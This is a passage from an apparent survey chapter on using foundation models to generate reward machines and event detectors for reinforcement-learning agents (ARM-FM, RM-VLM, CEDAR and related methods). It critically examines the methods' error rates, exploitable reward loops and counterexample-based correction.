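Baert and colleagues' method infers a machine from only a handful of robot videos, but someone still has to demonstrate the task. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description in ordinary language instead. A foundation model, a large AI model trained on very broad data, turns the description into a reward machine and writes the program that detects its events.

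### What the model writes

DoorKey is a task from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. The prompt describes the objects and the mission. It asks for a machine with few states and with rewards for intermediate progress, whose events are conditions on the environment and not actions. GPT-4o produced this machine:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
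|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | the agent is carrying a key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ | a door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₁ | the agent no longer has a key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₂ | the agent is on the green square | u₃ | 1.0 |

On any other input, the machine stays in its current state and outputs 0. The model also defined the vocabulary, including the events and their names, such as has_key for the first event.

Given a second prompt, the foundation model writes one Python function per event, and together these functions form the labelling function. They can read the simulator's internal state, such as the object on each square and what the agent is carrying. The function for has_key checks whether the agent is carrying a key, and the one for the door searches the grid for any open door. The door check is correct in DoorKey, which has only one door, but would be wrong in a building with several.

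The model also writes a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". Another program converts the instruction into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Instructions with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the agent can reuse what it learned about blue keys when it needs a red one.

### Who checks the result

A second foundation model acts as a critic. It checks the machine against a list of problems, including missing events, unreachable states and rewards that an agent could exploit, and then either approves the machine or lists changes for the first model to make. Another critic reviews the Python functions. A person can replace the critic in any round.

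The DoorKey machine needed three rounds and no human corrections. People intervened in three other cases:

- In UnlockPickup, the machine ignored the possibility that the agent might drop the key.
- In KeyCorridor, it gave too few intermediate rewards, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms.
- In the robot tasks from Meta-World, the agent grasped the object but did not move it to its destination, so a person rescaled the rewards.

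A careful reader could have found the first mistake before training. The last one is the kind of trial and error that Booth and colleagues found among human designers.

### Training and results

During training, the agent receives its usual observation and the embedding of the current machine state. Its reward is the environment's reward plus the machine's. The environment must therefore still detect success, and ARM-FM mainly automates the intermediate rewards.

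| Environment | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | keys, doors and obstacles | DQN, DQN with a curiosity bonus, a language model choosing the actions | near-perfect reward on the three hardest tasks, where the others made no progress |
| Craftium, a 3D world like Minecraft | collect wood, stone and iron, then mine a diamond | PPO | completed the whole sequence consistently, while PPO made minimal progress |
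| Meta-World | five robot-arm tasks | the same algorithm without a machine | higher success rates in most tasks |
| XLand-MiniGrid | up to ten tasks at once | agents with only the rewards, only the embeddings or neither | only the full method kept a high success rate with ten tasks |

These are averages over three runs. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two XLand tasks also solved, without further training, a third that combined familiar steps. None of the comparison agents had a handwritten or learned reward machine, so the results show that the generated machines help but not how they compare with those.

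### How often the output is wrong

Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured errors by having open-weight models of different sizes write machines, detectors and instructions for 1,000 XLand tasks. Larger models were correct more often, and Mistral-Small was better at writing machines than detectors. However, they used another language model to judge correctness. Both the judge and one of the strongest models tested came from the Qwen family, and nobody compared the judge's verdicts with the outcomes of actual attempts at the tasks.

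The machines and detectors printed in the paper also contain mistakes:

- The Craftium machine lists rewards for stone, iron and diamonds on transitions from its first state that do not exist. Read literally, it rewards only wood. The agent learned the whole sequence anyway, so the training program probably used a different version or ignored the state when it looked up rewards.
- In UnlockToUnlock, the detector for entering the goal room checks only whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns. It would fail if the room were anywhere else.
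- The Meta-World machine gives 0.2 for approaching the object, 0.4 for grasping it and −0.4 for letting go, which returns it to the starting state. An agent can repeat this and gain 0.2 each time. Twelve rounds earn 2.4, more than the 2.3 that the machine gives for taking a grasped object to its destination.

The loop matters because the paper proves that training on the combined reward preserves the best policy of the original task only under certain conditions. The proof assumes that no loop has a positive total reward and that finishing the task earns more than all the rewards before it. The paper states that all its machines meet these conditions, but the printed Meta-World machine does not. Agents trained with it still did well in most tasks, so they apparently did not rely on the loop. A short program could have found the loop by adding up the rewards around every cycle, without training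 an agent.

### Detecting events in images

ARM-FM's detectors need access to the simulator's internal state, which a robot with a camera does not have. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) replaces these detectors with a vision-language model that answers questions about images, such as "Is the drawer open?" A language model still writes the vocabulary and the machine.

A stricter test compared the generated machines with machines written by experts. The model made ten attempts at each of 12 tasks, and 114 of the 120 machines accepted the same event sequences as the expert's machine, up to a length of 15. The other six were malformed in ways a program can detect, such as having two transitions that could apply at once. When the model received the experts' vocabulary, all 120 machines were correct.

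The prompt made a large difference. The researchers asked the model for a separate small machine for each independent part of the task, and a program then combined these machines. When they asked for one complete machine instead, the model failed in all 30 attempts at three robot tasks whose steps could happen in different orders.

Detection was much less reliable than writing machines. The table shows results for the grid world and for individual events in the robot scene.

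| Event | Share of images where it holds | Correct answers | Detections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| grid world, all events | 6% | 99.6% | 95% |
| cube in the drawer | 17% | 99% | 98% |
| window unlocked | 55% | 97% | 98% |
| drawer open | 32% | 75% | 56% |
| window fully open | 36% | 59% | 43% |

A detector that always answered "not open" would be right about the window 64% of the time, which is better than the vision-language model. On the task of closing and locking both the drawer and the window, agents succeeded in 53% of tests, compared with 97% with the true labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92% from the same faulty rewards, so the drop in success also depends on how the agent learns.

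In the other three robot tasks, agents did about as well as they did with true labels. Like Prob-IRM, the method keeps a belief over machine states, but it also uses physical constraints. For instance, a locked drawer cannot be open, so a false report of an open drawer has little effect while the drawer is probably locked. When the task was to open both the drawer and the window, agents succeeded in 98% of tests with this belief and in 59% when they treated every detection as true.

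Breaking the task into events also worked better than asking the vision-language model to judge the whole task. For putting a cube in the drawer and opening the window, agents with a machine succeeded in 73% of tests, while agents rewarded by the model's overall judgement succeeded in at most 2%. On the grid, the method matched Li and colleagues' method, which trains its detectors on correct labels.

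Some manual work remains, because Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured each detector's error rates on trajectories with true labels. They also trained all their agents with the experts' machines, so they did not test generated machines together with image-based detectors.

### What would reveal a wrong specification

In the building where the agent can reach the office only by way of the coffee machine, ISA leaves coffee out of the task machine it learns. A foundation model given the description "bring coffee to the office" would almost certainly include it. If the model left it out, a reader could see the omission.

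But the description does not mention decorations, so a machine that ignores them matches it perfectly. Nothing in the description shows that breaking a decoration should count as a failure. ISA would learn this from the first attempt in which the agent broke one.

| Mistake | Evidence against a written machine | Evidence against a learned machine |
|---|---|---|
| the coffee step is missing and there is only one route | the description | none from attempts in that building |
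| the machine ignores decorations, which the description does not mention | a failed attempt, if somebody compares it with the machine | a failed attempt |
| the coffee detector also fires at a broken coffee machine | an unsuccessful delivery, if somebody compares it with the machine | equal label traces with different outcomes |

ARM-FM does not compare its machine with outcomes. If the machine reaches its final state but the environment gives no reward for success, one of them must be wrong. ISA would store that attempt as a counterexample, whereas ARM-FM adds the two rewards together and continues training.

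### Correcting generated machines with counterexamples

Several groups have combined the two approaches. The closest match is the method of Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues, in which the SAT solver is constrained by an automaton that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote. In one of their driving tasks, the automaton required the car to pass a particular intersection on the way to its destination, although the task allowed any route. When the car earned a reward by another route, the method sent that trace back to the language model, which then wrote an automaton without the extra requirement.

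This combination could also restore the coffee step in the building with a single route to the office. An automaton that requires coffee would rule out the short machine, which no attempt in that building can do. But as with ISA's negative examples, no attempt there could show that the requirement was wrong.

*L\*LM* (2024) divides the work similarly. A language model answers questions about whether particular event sequences fit the task, and the resulting automaton must agree with every labelled example. Allowing the model to answer "unsure" improved the results.

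*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) uses such questions to learn automata that control an agent in Minecraft. These automata describe skills and constraints, such as sleeping at night, but do not output rewards. Failed attempts serve as counterexamples, and people can provide more. In demonstrations with three constraints, people supplied four to eight counterexamples for each.

Another experiment introduced errors into correct automata for collecting 16 kinds of item and measured how often running them in the simulator exposed the error. The average detection rate was 94%, but for emerald ore it was only 49%. Some mistakes may never show up, because if the vocabulary lacks an event that part of the instruction depends on, the automaton can ignore that part and still pass every check.

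In all three methods, the counterexamples correct the automaton but not the code of a detector. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) does correct detectors, but its counterexamples come from a solver instead of real attempts. For each step, a language model writes one formula that is true when the step is complete and another that is true when the agent is close to the relevant object. These formulas control a behaviour tree, a structure of connected subtasks whose leaves are small reward machines. The solver then searches a symbolic model of the environment for trajectories that break certain rules. One such rule is that whenever the whole task is complete, every step must have been completed at some point.

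In one grid task, the language model's formula for a completed step was true only when the simulator reported the door as open. The agent hid the door while standing in the doorway, so the simulator reported no state for it and the formula became false. The solver found that the step could not stay completed, and the model added the hidden door to the formula. In a robot task, the solver found a trajectory in which a block reached its target before the gripper counted as close, and the model increased the distance limit.

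These checks took less than ten minutes and needed no trained agent. However, a person has to supply the symbolic model and the formula for overall success. If that formula requires only that the agent be in the office, the solver will not flag an arrival without coffee. For the robot arm, the symbolic model was also a simplification, so formulas that pass the check could still fail in the full simulation.
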